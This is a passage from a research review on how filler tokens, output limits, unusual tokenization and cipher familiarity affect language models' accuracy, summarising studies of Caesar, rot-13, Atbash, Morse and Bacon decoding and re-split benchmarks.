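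Many recent models benefit from extra tokens in the prompt. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt (2025) gave models arithmetic problems with five to seven operations. Some prompts ended with the numbers from 1 to 100 as filler, and others contained the problem ten times.

| Model | Plain prompt | With filler | With repeated problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46.8% | 58.7% | 59.8% |
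| Gemini 3 Pro | 53.2% | 31.8% | 68.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.0% | 26.2% | 33.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 15.8% | 14.3% | 14.2% |
| Qwen3 235B | 16.2% | 15.0% | 15.5% |

The changes for GPT-4.1 and Qwen3 were too small to distinguish from chance, as was GPT-5.2's gain from filler. Claude Opus 4.5 benefited most from filler at around 100 numbers and benefited less at 1,000.

Gemini 3 Pro gained 15 points from repeats and lost 21 from filler, so the effect of extra tokens depends on what they contain. It also depends on the task. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) describes another experiment by Greenblatt, in which counting to 300 raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 18% to 34% on questions that require chaining three facts.

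Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) separated the effects of content and length more directly in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*. Across seven models and several benchmarks, repeating the prompt significantly improved accuracy in 47 of 70 comparisons and never significantly reduced it. Padding the prompt with full stops to the same length did not help. Their explanation is that a token can attend only to earlier tokens, so the model processes the start of a prompt before it has seen the end. A second copy lets the model process the start again with the whole prompt in view. A cipher adds tokens but does not give the model this second reading.

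Brauer and colleagues examined how two open models use filler internally. On small systems of equations, dots and similar filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31.1% to 61.0% and Kimi K2's from 18.4% to 36.4%. The researchers then translated the internal state at each filler position into the number it most resembled. When the problem was to add two numerical facts, such as the atomic numbers of two elements, the first number appeared early in the filler, the second later, and the sum just before the answer. When the researchers copied these states from one problem into another, the model sometimes gave the first problem's answer, so it was using them.

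The computation looked like an ordinary single pass spread over more positions, rather than a written derivation, where each intermediate result appears just before the model writes it down. This is consistent with the extra tokens adding places to compute but not sequential steps.

Filler placed before the question gave no benefit on these tasks. Most of the extra tokens in a ciphered question also come before the model has read the whole question, and unlike filler dots, they have to be decoded. So although filler experiments show that extra tokens can help a model, the extra tokens in a ciphered question are much less likely to help.

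Not every gain from filler comes from extra computation on the problem. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) tested 13 models in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* and again found large differences between them. Counting to 100 raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on four-digit multiplication from 71.8% to 81.8%, but made no difference for Qwen3-235B. In one test, some types of filler improved Qwen3-235B's multiplication even when the researchers prevented the filler from attending to the question. The model couldn't have used those filler positions to compute on the question, so the gain must have had another cause, such as a shift in how the model distributes its attention.

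Filler could also lower accuracy through effects unrelated to reasoning. Lists of animals, fruits or colours reduced Qwen3.5-397B's multiplication accuracy from about 90% to nearly zero, and these drops coincided with a switch from the short answer format to long outputs. Unusual text in a cipher test could have the same effect, and the low score would look like a failure to multiply.

### When an output limit cuts off the answer

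An answer cut off by a token limit counts as wrong, so *What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends checking how many answers hit the limit before trusting a score. When *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) reduced one model's limit from about 8,000 tokens to 2,048, 93.3% of the answers hit the limit and average accuracy on mathematics problems fell from 62.4% to 31.9%. Partial reasoning can be worse than none. In *Broken Chains* (2026), Gemini solved 67% of a set of competition problems without written reasoning, but only 17% when its reasoning was cut short.

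Raising the token limit beyond a certain point makes almost no difference. In one experiment in *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), raising the limit from 256 to 1,024 tokens improved 197 of 512 answers and made none worse. In another, raising it from 1,024 to 4,096 improved none of 1,319 answers and made one worse. That point depends on the task and the model. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) used a limit of 32,768 tokens, which cut off fewer than 1% of answers on one set of mathematics problems but up to 11% on a harder one.

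A token limit that is ample for English can be too small for a cipher. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, a solution that takes 1,000 tokens in English fits easily. In a Caesar cipher, the same solution would take about 2,480 tokens, so the model would reach the limit before the answer. The longest solution that fits is equivalent to about 826 English tokens in a Caesar cipher and 258 in Bacon's. Researchers may therefore need a way to match budgets other than setting the same token limit.

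The decryption tests by Maskey and colleagues may have left models too little room for their working. The tests allowed 1,536 output tokens and asked models to explain their thinking as well as give the decrypted text. The decrypted text averages only about 96 tokens, but an average text in Bacon's cipher takes 760, so a model that copied it out twice while decoding it would have 16 tokens left. One of the models, o4-mini, reasons at length before it answers, and would have had even less room if the limit also covered its hidden reasoning.

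The models almost never decoded Bacon's cipher, but the 1,536-token limit on answers may not have been the cause. Morse texts were nearly as long, at 661 tokens, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet decoded 96% of them exactly. Bacon's cipher is also much rarer in training text, so the models may not have known it well enough. A researcher could count how many answers in each cipher stopped at the limit and run those again with a higher one. If the models still failed, the limit would not explain the failures.

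## Can models understand ordinary text that is split into unusual tokens?

Models can mostly understand ordinary text split into unusual tokens if they have been trained to answer requests. In the main English study, three such models kept between 62% and 91% of their usual scores when the text was split into single characters. This is the cleanest test of fragmentation because it changes the tokens without changing the words, spelling or meaning.

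### Changing the split but not the text

A tokenizer normally turns a given text into one token sequence, called the canonical tokenization. But its vocabulary also contains smaller tokens that can spell the same text. The word "cat" and the space before it may form a single token, but a researcher can instead give the model the space followed by "cat", or the space followed by "c" and "at". These alternatives are called non-canonical tokenizations, and their number grows exponentially with the text's length. Models see almost none of them in training.

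Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, call splitting the same text into different tokens "unusually clean" compared with other ways of disturbing a prompt. A typo also breaks a word into odd tokens, but it changes the spelling and sometimes the meaning, so a wrong answer could have several causes. With re-splitting, the only possible causes are the fragmentation and the extra length and changed computation that come with it.

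Zheng and colleagues tested unusual splits on 20 benchmarks, using three instruction-tuned models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. In one condition, they randomly broke the canonical tokens into smaller ones, with every finer split equally likely. In the other, they made every character its own token. Splitting English text into single characters roughly quadruples its token count, whereas a Caesar shift multiplies it by only about 2.5.

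### Accuracy on English benchmarks

With random splits, Qwen-2.5-7B kept 93.4% of its usual score on average, Llama-3.1-8B kept 87.7% and OLMo-2-7B kept 73.1%. With single-character splits, they kept 90.8%, 79.4% and 62.0%, respectively. The models that scored higher on ordinary text also lost less.

Two of the benchmarks test mathematical reasoning. GSM8K consists of school-level word problems and MATH of competition problems.

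| Test and model | Usual split | Random split | Single characters | Share of score kept with single characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen | 87.3 | 81.2 | 78.8 | 90% |
| GSM8K, Llama | 82.0 | 70.3 | 66.0 | 80% |
| GSM8K, OLMo | 73.9 | 50.8 | 38.1 | 52% |
| MATH, Qwen | 53.9 | 51.5 | 51.2 | 95% |
| MATH, Llama | 32.0 | 27.8 | 22.3 | 70% |
| MATH, OLMo | 22.7 | 17.5 | 13.5 | 59% |

OLMo lost almost half its GSM8K score without any cipher, so if its score halved on the same problems in a cipher, fragmentation and length could account for the whole drop. The same result from Qwen would need another explanation. A researcher therefore has to measure how much fragmentation lowers the score of the model being tested, rather than rely on a figure from another model.

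Scores did not consistently fall more on harder problems. Qwen and OLMo kept a larger share of their scores on MATH than on GSM8K, while Llama kept a smaller share.

All three models kept more of their scores on tests with free-form answers than on multiple-choice tests, where the instructions told them to give only the answer. Zheng and colleagues suggest that this is because the models wrote their answers in canonical tokens, so after a few words they had some normal text of their own to build on. The advantage of free-form answers may be larger than it looks, because guessing raises multiple-choice scores.

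### Finer splits and harmful splits

Zheng and colleagues varied how finely the tokenizer split text by making it skip each merge with a set probability, from 0.1 to 0.9. Skipping more merges produced more tokens, and the models' average performance generally fell as the token count rose.

But some splits do much more damage than others. Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob (2026), in *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior*, found that most single splits barely affected how well a model predicted the text that should follow, and 39.2% helped. The worst split cut the probability of that text to less than a fiftieth of its original value. Two texts with the same token inflation could therefore differ a lot in difficulty, depending on where the splits fall.

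### Tasks that improve

Llama-3.1-8B did better on some tasks with an unusual split. Splitting the text into single characters raised its accuracy from 66.5% to 73.5% at counting letters in a word, from 49.7% to 57.4% at finding words to fit an acronym, and from 68.6% to 82.9% at choosing the right description of a piece of computer code. When Zheng and colleagues grouped digits in threes from the right instead of from the left, its accuracy on sums with ten-digit numbers rose from 36.5% to 70.2%.

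Extra tokens are therefore not harmful in themselves. Decoding a letter substitution is also a task about letters, so a model might decode rot-13 more accurately from single letters than from the tokenizer's usual fragments, even though the text would take more tokens. But single characters don't help on every letter task. They lowered Llama's score from 68.0 to 52.7 on CUTE, a benchmark that includes spelling and rearranging letters.

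Jain and colleagues gave OLMo-2-7B programming problems, each split into tokens in many different ways. The model solved a few that it had not solved in repeated attempts with the usual split, though it did worse overall with unusual splits. One wrong answer under one split is therefore weak evidence that the model can't solve a problem.

### Why base models fail

A base model is trained to continue text but not to answer requests. When Zheng and colleagues gave base versions of OLMo 2 and Llama 3.1 prompts split into single characters, the models wrote near-gibberish. At best, 32% of the words in their output were among the 10,000 most common English words. When someone who likes to have guests asked for a recipe, one model began its answer "I aam glade tio hear". The rest of the sentence was about having guests at home, so the model had apparently understood at least part of the request.

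Zheng and colleagues ran two tests to separate understanding from writing. In the first, a model had to repeat a word split into single characters. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B got 90.8% right and the instruction-tuned version 92.0%, so both could identify the words. In the second, the model was given a misspelled word in its usual tokens and a correctly spelled word split into single characters, and had to pick the misspelled one. The base model was right 48.2% of the time and the instruction-tuned model 55.8%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

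The researchers conclude that both the base model and the instruction-tuned model understand the words but treat the odd splits as misspellings. A base model continues a text in the same style, so it produces misspellings too. An instruction-tuned model has learned to answer fluently even when a user writes badly.

To find out which part of the training matters, the researchers trained a small Llama base model on requests and answers in several formats. The model learned to handle text split into single characters when markers separated the request from the answer, even if the markers were just the labels "Question" and "Answer". Common words made up 79% of its output with the standard format but only 7% without markers. Markers were not enough without real requests, since the share was 18% when the researchers cut ordinary answers in two and labelled the halves as request and answer.

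Jain and colleagues found a similar change in OLMo-2-7B. The model did much better on programming problems with unusual splits after supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train a model on example requests and answers. It also improved on problems with the usual split, so part of the gain came from better programming rather than better understanding of unusual splits.

These findings make the results of any cipher test on a base model harder to interpret. If the model replies to a ciphered question with nonsense, it may have failed to understand the question, or it may have understood it and then imitated its strange appearance. Asking the model to repeat or translate the question would help distinguish these two cases.

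### Other languages

The losses are larger in many other languages. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, tested three instruction-tuned models on six tasks in 27 languages, including English. One task, MGSM, consists of school-level mathematics problems. The drops in the table are relative, so a fall from 60% to 45% is a drop of 25%.

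| Model | Average drop, random splits | Average drop, single characters | MGSM drop, random splits | MGSM drop, single characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.7% | 41.0% | 27.5% | 48.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 11.4% | 16.1% | 19.9% | 21.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 9.9% | 20.9% | 7.9% | 17.6% |

Llama-3.1-8B lost about a fifth of its score in English in the study by Zheng and colleagues, but about two fifths here, where the tasks were different and mostly in other languages. Gemma scored highest on ordinary text but lost more than Qwen when text was split into single characters, so a stronger model is not always more robust.

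Ghosh and Jyothi report that models are more sensitive to unusual splits in languages whose words the tokenizer already breaks into many pieces. They found a related pattern within single languages, using school science exam questions. If a model was equally likely to answer two English questions correctly with the usual split, the question with 0.1 more tokens per word had about 10% lower odds of a correct answer under an unusual split. The relationship was nearly as strong in Chinese but much weaker in Basque and Italian.

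Some languages are already split so finely that little further splitting is possible. Qwen's tokenizer, for example, splits Gujarati almost into single characters. A typical Gujarati sentence has only about a dozen possible tokenizations with Qwen's vocabulary, compared with about 10⁶⁰ with Gemma's. Splitting the science questions into single characters lowered Qwen's accuracy in Gujarati only from 54.3% to 52.8%, while Gemma's fell from 60.8% to 50.3%. Since Qwen had learned Gujarati from tiny fragments, the harm seems to come from fragments that a model isn't used to, not simply from small ones.

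Ghosh and Jyothi also tried to separate the effect of the split from the effect of length by repeating the science questions with only those unusual splits that added at most 5% more tokens. Accuracy fell from 78.9% to 71.1% in Hungarian and from 66.9% to 62.5% in Hindi, so moving the token boundaries lowered accuracy even with almost no added length. In English, accuracy barely changed, from 88.0% to 87.9%, and in French it rose slightly. A split that adds so few tokens may leave most English words intact, so the English result doesn't show whether boundaries or length cause the larger losses when text is split into single characters.

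Random splits lowered the scores of larger models less. On MGSM, scores fell by 21.1% for a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, 19.9% for one with 8 billion and 16.2% for one with 14 billion, although the three models' scores with standard tokenization were almost the same. All these studies used fairly small open models, because researchers need direct control over the tokens a model receives. If the trend with size continues, the scores of the largest current models should fall even less.

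### Training on varied splits

At least part of the weakness comes from training, and further training can remove it. Steger, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, report that random splits reduced accuracy by 29.8% in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model trained only on canonical tokens. They then fine-tuned the model on variously split puzzles about the letters in words. Its accuracy on such puzzles stayed almost constant however finely they split the test questions.

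Ghosh and Jyothi had less success with a similar method. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on about 1,100 English science questions, each split into tokens in up to 30 different ways. The model's accuracy on text split into single characters, averaged over all languages, rose from 66.0% to 69.2%. But its accuracy with the usual split rose too, so the relative drop between the usual split and single characters hardly changed, from 16.0% to 15.5%. Steger and colleagues' method may have worked better because they used about nine times as many training questions and tested the model on the same kind of puzzle it was trained on.

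### How models rebuild words

There is good evidence that a model answering questions split into single characters first puts the words back together, rather than reasoning about the letters directly. *From Tokens to Words* (Kaplan, Oren and colleagues, 2024) took words that are normally single tokens, split them into two to five pieces, and found the vocabulary entry closest to the model's internal state at each word's last piece. In Llama 2 7B, for 93.2% of the split words, the closest entry in at least one layer was the original whole word.

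Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, extended this to whole questions in single characters. They measured word recovery with a decoding score. Every token enters the network as an embedding, a fixed list of numbers. At each layer, the researchers compared the internal state at every character with the embeddings of all the tokens in the vocabulary, and kept the five best matches. The score is the share of the question's canonical tokens that appear anywhere among those matches:

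R = (canonical tokens found among the matches) / (canonical tokens in the question)

Repeated tokens count once. If "What is natural gas?" normally has five tokens and four of them appear at some layer, the score for that layer is 80%. A match anywhere in the question counts, so a token that appears by chance at an unrelated position could raise the score. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis, counting only matches at a word's own letters. The scores were slightly lower, but the patterns across layers and models were the same.

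A model might rebuild words without using them, so Yang and colleagues also disrupted the rebuilding. A model's internal state is a list of numbers, and each word corresponds to a direction in the space of such lists. At the letters of a word, they subtracted the part of the state that pointed in that word's direction, replacing the state h with h − (h·w)w, where w is a unit vector in that direction. Accuracy fell substantially when they did this from an early layer onward, but hardly changed when they began in a late layer. The models evidently rely on the rebuilt words in the early layers and no longer need them in the late ones. The small effect in late layers is also some reassurance that the subtraction doesn't simply damage a model at every layer.

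In a third experiment, they blocked attention only between letters of the same word. Doing this in the first five layers lowered the recovery score in all three models, and doing it from the early layers onward greatly reduced accuracy. In one example, given "What is the capital of France?" in single characters, the model normally gave "Paris" a probability of 0.9998. Blocking attention only among the letters of "France" lowered that to 0.18, with "Rome" at 0.17 and "Berlin" at 0.12. The model still favored capitals, but it had lost most of the information about which country the question named.

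Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, traced the steps in more detail, mainly in Llama 2 7B. In one of the first layers, attention carries a weak signal from the first piece of a word to the last. The layer's feed-forward network, which processes each position separately, then combines that signal with the last piece. The same two steps occurred in all 12 models they tested. Words split into more pieces need more layers, but Llama 2, which has 32 layers, had mostly rebuilt two-piece words by layer 2 and six-piece words by layer 6. Even a badly fragmented word therefore leaves most of the network for other processing.

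A model can fail to rebuild a word that is split into only two pieces. Llama 2 rebuilds "advanced" from "ad" and "vanced", but not from "advance" and "d". After the second split, the continuations it predicts include "raft" and "iet", as if the "d" were the start of "draft" or "diet". It also rebuilds "poor" from "po" and "or" much better than "error" from "err" and "or". These differences help explain why a few splits do much more harm than others.

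### Recovery scores do not rank models

In Yang and colleagues' results on four question-answering benchmarks, the models that recover the most words are not the ones that lose the least accuracy.

| Model | Words recovered at the best layer | Percentage points lost with single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 96–97% | 3.5–7.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51–55% | 2.3–9.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 56–71% | 30.8–35.8 |

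Qwen recovers about half the words and loses little accuracy, while Llama recovers more but loses over 30 points. One reason is that Llama recovers only about a quarter of the words in its early layers and most of the others much later. Removing the words recovered early badly damaged Llama's accuracy, but removing words after the later stage had little effect, so Llama seems to recover most words too late to use them.

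Within a family of models, early word recovery correlates with robustness. On an easy set of science questions, Qwen2.5's accuracy fell by 24.5 points with 1.5 billion parameters, 6.7 with 3 billion and 2.3 with 7 billion, and the larger versions recovered more words early. Timing can't explain all the differences between families, though. Mistral-7B recovered words much as Qwen2.5-7B did, but its accuracy fell by 58.4 points to 25.1%, about chance for questions with four options.

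The decoding score may also miss some words that a model can use, because it counts a word only if the internal state resembles that word's standard embedding. Busigin and Pinter, whose measure also relies on resemblance to a standard form, point out that a model could represent a word differently and still work with it. This could explain why Qwen does so well despite an apparent recovery rate of one half. A recovery score is useful for studying how a model reads fragments, but it can't replace a test of the model's accuracy.

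### What changes in a cipher

In all these benchmark tests, the researchers re-split only the input. Zheng and colleagues found that the models consistently answered in canonical tokens, so on GSM8K the problem was split unusually but the models' working was not. The results therefore concern how well models read unusual splits. Continuing from one may be much harder. In *Are you going to finish that?* (2026), models predicted the right next token 60% to 95.6% less often when a prompt stopped partway through a token.

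The input also consisted of real words. When a model receives "seven" as five separate letters, it can recover a word it learned in training. To recover that word from its rot-13 version, "frira", the model has to undo the cipher first.

Kaplan and colleagues provide some evidence of how much word recovery depends on familiar spelling. When they swapped, deleted or added a letter to make a typo, the share of words that Llama 2 recovered in at least one layer fell from 93.2% to 66%. Rot-13 is a larger change than these typos because it replaces every letter. They also made nonwords by shuffling the pieces of real words, and a simple classifier could distinguish the model's internal states for words from those for nonwords with 89% accuracy. Even among real words that normally take several tokens, 22.6% did not appear as whole words in any layer.

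A model's loss on re-split English therefore measures how well it handles fragments of words it knows. If the loss is small and the same model fails on ciphered text with a similar number of tokens, fragmentation of familiar words is unlikely to be the main cause. But this loss doesn't measure how well the model handles fragments that spell nothing it knows, so some researchers re-split puzzles written in disguised symbols. With a common cipher such as rot-13, the model may also have seen some ciphered words often enough to know them.

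## Do models handle common ciphers better than rare ones that split alike?

Most of the models tested in 2023 and 2024 decoded common ciphers far better than rare ones, even when both kinds broke text into about the same number of tokens. Fragmentation and length can't easily explain this gap, which suggests that it comes from how much practice a model got with each cipher in training. In newer models that write a long chain of thought before answering, the gap has nearly disappeared on easy text but can return on harder text.

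### Twenty-five similar ciphers

Rot-13 is one of 25 shift ciphers, which move every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet (twelve in rot-12). They all keep the spaces and the number of letters and produce letter sequences that are rare in English, so token inflation should be similar for all of them.

Unlike in a token-level cipher, the match is only approximate, because a word may happen to contain a familiar fragment under one shift but not another. These differences should mostly cancel out over a hundred sentences.

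People use some shifts much more often than others. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) counted examples of each shift in C4, a large collection of web text. The three most common were one, three and thirteen (rot-13). Rot-13 was about 60 times as common as rot-2 and over 100 times as common as rot-12. A shift of one is the simplest to explain, Julius Caesar used a shift of three, and forum users hide spoilers and puzzle hints with rot-13.

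### The first results, from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

McCoy and colleagues used each of the 25 shifts to encipher 100 sentences from a news site. They told the models which shift to undo and showed them one example. Each score is the share of sentences that a model decoded exactly.

| Shift | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.76 |
| 13 | 0.21 | 0.51 |
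| All others | 0.00 | Below 0.03 |

GPT-4's failure at a shift of two is hard to explain unless the model is less familiar with that shift. Someone who can count back one letter or three can also count back two. Token fragmentation could explain the failure only if it were mild at shifts of one and three but severe at two, and nothing about the tokenizer suggests that.

When GPT-4 failed, it often wrote a fluent sentence unrelated to the message. It decoded one rot-10 sentence, about a doctor who founded a university and a newspaper, as the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech. If GPT-4 had misread only a few fragments, it would more likely have gotten a few words wrong. It seems to have had no usable rule for the cipher and to have produced text that was likely in general.

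GPT-4 did better with shifts of one and three than with rot-13, by far the most common shift in C4, so frequency doesn't explain everything. McCoy and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's training data may differ from C4. Rot-13 appears mostly in forums, while shifts of one and three appear mostly in texts that explain ciphers. The type of example could matter as much as the number, since the original text usually appears next to the ciphertext in an explanation but not in a forum spoiler. Small shifts may also be easier once a model has learned them.

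The researchers also considered whether tokenization made the test unfair, because a model that receives whole words as tokens might not know their letters. When asked to spell 1,000 single-token words, GPT-3.5 got 99.8% right and GPT-4 got 99.9%. This test covers ordinary words but not the odd fragments in ciphertext, so it doesn't prove that the models could identify the letters in a ciphered sentence. But difficulty with fragments should lower scores at every shift, rather than at all but three of them.

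*Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped...* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a later version of the study, added Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0 and compared rot-13 with rot-12, which requires almost the same amount of counting. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 were all significantly better at decoding rot-13 than rot-12. Llama 3 and Gemini scored near zero on both, so a floor effect hides any difference. Claude 3 also did well on some rare shifts, so it had learned something more general than a few common ciphers, but it was still most accurate on rot-13.

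### Rare tasks with the same tokens

Different shifts produce different ciphertexts, so comparing them leaves a small doubt about whether tokenization affects the results. McCoy and colleagues removed that doubt with a test that used no ciphers, in which models sorted a list of words into either alphabetical or reverse alphabetical order. Both tasks use the same list, and their answers contain the same words in a different order, so the tokens are almost identical.

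GPT-4 scored 0.80 when sorting a list in alphabetical order and 0.32 in reverse alphabetical order, which is about 150 times rarer in C4. Reversing an order is not hard in itself, because GPT-4 scored 0.82 when sorting numbers in ascending order and 0.80 in descending order, and those two orders are mentioned about equally often in C4.

Pig Latin gave a more gradual comparison. It moves the consonants at the start of a word to the end and adds "ay", so "frogs" becomes "ogsfray". Writers treat words that start with a vowel differently, turning "and" into "andway", "anday", "andyay" or "andhay". In the Pile, another large text collection, these four versions appeared 68, 46, 26 and 8 times. The versions differ by only a letter or so in a minority of words, but GPT-4's accuracy at translating English into Pig Latin rose with the version's frequency, from 0.23 to 0.42. The version made no significant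 difference when GPT-4 translated back into English, perhaps because an unfamiliar ending is easier to remove than to produce.

### Words of exactly two tokens

Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, controlled tokenization more closely. They joined three-letter tokens to four-letter tokens to make seven-letter strings that GPT-4's tokenizer splits into two pieces, such as "mar" and "iner" in "mariner". They ranked the strings by the probability that GPT-2, an older model, assigned them, and selected 150 at each of five levels. The strings ranged from words such as "shrines" and "paywall" at the top level to nonsense such as "xcbrouw" at the bottom. They then enciphered the strings with all 25 shifts and tested GPT-4 on 100 strings from each level.

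Prabhakar and colleagues apply the two-token rule to the plain string and report no similar control for the ciphered one. "Mariner" becomes "znevare" in rot-13 and "qevmriv" in rot-4, and the tokenizer may split these into different numbers of tokens. The rule therefore controls the token count of the answer but not that of the ciphered input.

Their main prompt makes this gap less serious. In it, Prabhakar and colleagues told GPT-4 to decode one letter per line, in the form "f -> s". Once the model has copied a letter onto its own line, the way the tokenizer split the ciphered word no longer matters for decoding that letter. They also chose models strong enough to make few copying errors. Most of the remaining errors should therefore come from converting single letters, which takes the same number of tokens at every shift.

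Without any working, GPT-4 scored zero at most shifts. With one letter per line, it averaged 32%. To find out what determined its success, the researchers fitted a logistic regression, a statistical model that estimates how several factors together affect the chance of a right answer. Four factors had a highly significant effect:

- the probability of the answer, as measured by GPT-2
- the frequency of the shift in C4
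- the size of the shift, k
- the smallest number of places that undoes the shift, which is min(k, 26 − k), because moving back 25 places is the same as moving forward one

The regression also included GPT-2's probability for the ciphered string, a rough measure of how unusual the ciphertext looks, but it was not a significant factor. This result provides no evidence that stranger ciphertext caused the failures, although GPT-2 and GPT-4 use different tokenizers, so the measure can't fully reflect how GPT-4's tokenizer splits the text.

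In rot-13, GPT-4 decoded 70% of the most probable answers and 26% of the least probable. All the answers had two tokens, so their length can't explain the difference. Accuracy also varied with the size of the shift, falling as it grew from one to twelve and rising again towards 25. This suggests that GPT-4 counts through the alphabet in whichever direction is shorter and sometimes miscounts.

Accuracy jumped at rot-13, though by that rule it should be the hardest shift, since it is thirteen places away in both directions. Prabhakar and colleagues take this as strong evidence of memorization, meaning that the model had practised this common cipher in training. Claude 3 and Llama 3.1 showed similar patterns.

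Part of the jump could also come from rot-13's symmetry rather than its frequency. The researchers found that GPT-4 sometimes shifted letters the right number of places in the wrong direction. With any other shift this gives a wrong letter, but thirteen places forward and thirteen places back lead to the same one.

Comparing GPT-4's working with its final answers suggests that symmetry is not the main cause. The table gives counts out of 100 strings.

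| String and shift | All steps right | Final answer right | Right answer after a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probable, rot-4 | 26 | 53 | 34 |
| Probable, rot-13 | 16 | 70 | 55 |
| Improbable, rot-4 | 21 | 8 | 1 |
| Improbable, rot-13 | 16 | 26 | 19 |

GPT-4 got all the steps right less often in rot-13 than in rot-4, but it gave more correct answers. Its advantage in rot-13 came from cases where the final answer was correct despite an error in the working. It recovered 19 improbable strings this way in rot-13, compared with one in rot-4. GPT-4 could have guessed a probable word from the letters it had right, but not a string like "xcbrouw". Prabhakar and colleagues suggest that the model can also go directly from the ciphertext to the answer in rot-13, but not in rarer shifts.

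The results of two changes to the prompt fit this account. When the worked example in the prompt wrongly used rot-14, GPT-4 decoded rot-13 about as well as before, so it was relying more on what it had learned in training than on the example. When the researchers told it to write a star in place of each decoded letter, its accuracy dropped to about what it was with no written working, so it needed to write down the letters themselves.

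The researchers also replaced the letters with numbers, so that GPT-4 had to subtract the shift, such as 13, from each number in a list and wrap around at 26. Its accuracy was then nearly perfect at all shifts. GPT-4 could therefore do the arithmetic of a shift cipher, which is a reason not to treat its failures with letters as general failures of reasoning. But the change removed three possible difficulties at once, so it doesn't show which of them caused the failures. The model no longer had to know the alphabet or separate the text into letters, and there were no familiar words for it to drift towards.

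### Caesar and Atbash, Morse and Bacon

Maskey and colleagues' decryption scores allow a similar comparison between other types of cipher. Token inflation is almost the same for Caesar (about 2.5) and Atbash (about 2.4), and similar for Morse (about 7) and Bacon (about 8). The prompts contained either no examples or one example of each cipher. The scores are again the share of texts decoded exactly.

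| Cipher | GPT-4o, no examples | GPT-4o, examples | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, no examples | o4-mini, examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caesar | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Atbash | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Morse | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| Bacon | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The number of tokens doesn't determine the score. GPT-4o scored higher on Morse than on Caesar without examples, and only slightly lower with them, though Morse takes nearly three times as many tokens. Maskey and colleagues attribute the pattern to familiarity, since Caesar and Morse are common in training text and Atbash and Bacon are rare. But they did not count how often each cipher appears, and the ciphers in each pair also differ in other ways.

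The Caesar cipher tested moves every letter three places. In Atbash, the distance varies by letter, from one place for M and N to thirteen for G and T. A model that counts through the alphabet would therefore make more errors in Atbash even if it had seen both ciphers equally often. The models also had to identify the cipher themselves, so some failures on Atbash may be failures to recognize it. GPT-4o did read some of the Atbash text. Without examples, its answers averaged 0.51 on a scale of similarity to the original where random guesses score about 0.19.

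Not every model had GPT-4o's trouble with Atbash. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o4-mini decoded it almost as well as Caesar, so a token inflation of about 2.4 doesn't prevent a model from decoding a less common cipher.

The comparison of Morse and Bacon is weaker evidence that familiarity helps, because tokens can cross letter boundaries in Bacon's cipher but not in Morse. The models may have failed at Bacon because they had seldom seen it, because they couldn't find the boundaries between letters, or both. Putting a space after each letter's five symbols would remove the second difficulty without making the cipher more common. Without examples, GPT-4o's similarity score on Bacon was 0.16, no better than a random guess, so its score of zero reflects a complete failure rather than a few wrong letters.

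### Familiar words or a familiar rule

A model familiar with a cipher could have learned the rule for converting letters, or it could have memorized the ciphered forms of common words, such as "wkh" for "the" in a Caesar cipher. Testing the model on nonsense text distinguishes the two, because it can't have memorized the ciphered form of a word that doesn't exist.

*Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (Musawi and Lu, 2025) tested GPT-4o on 25 texts of real words and 25 of nonsense words, using several shifts.

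| Task and text | Shift of 3 | Shift of 6 | Shift of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding, real words | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Decoding, nonsense | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Encoding, real words | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Encoding, nonsense | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.04 |

With real words, GPT-4o did best at a shift of three in both tasks, but that advantage disappeared with nonsense words. The nonsense-word scores differ by three texts at most, which could easily be chance. Musawi and Lu conclude that GPT-4o had memorized how certain words look in a Caesar cipher.

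Results from another of their prompts support this. GPT-4o had to write out a table of all the letter conversions before answering. It nearly always produced a table in a valid format, and whenever it did, the conversions were correct. But its overall score on real words with this prompt was 0.80 at a shift of three, 0.10 at six and 0.02 at nine. A model that looked up each letter in its table would have done equally well at all three. GPT-4o evidently could produce the right conversions for the rarer shifts but failed to apply them, while at a shift of three it had some other way to reach the answer.

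If that other way is memory for ciphered words, familiarity and fragmentation overlap as explanations. A fixed shift always turns a common word into the same fragments, so practice could teach the model to read those particular fragments. Two shifts with the same token inflation could then differ in difficulty because the model has learned the fragments of only one.

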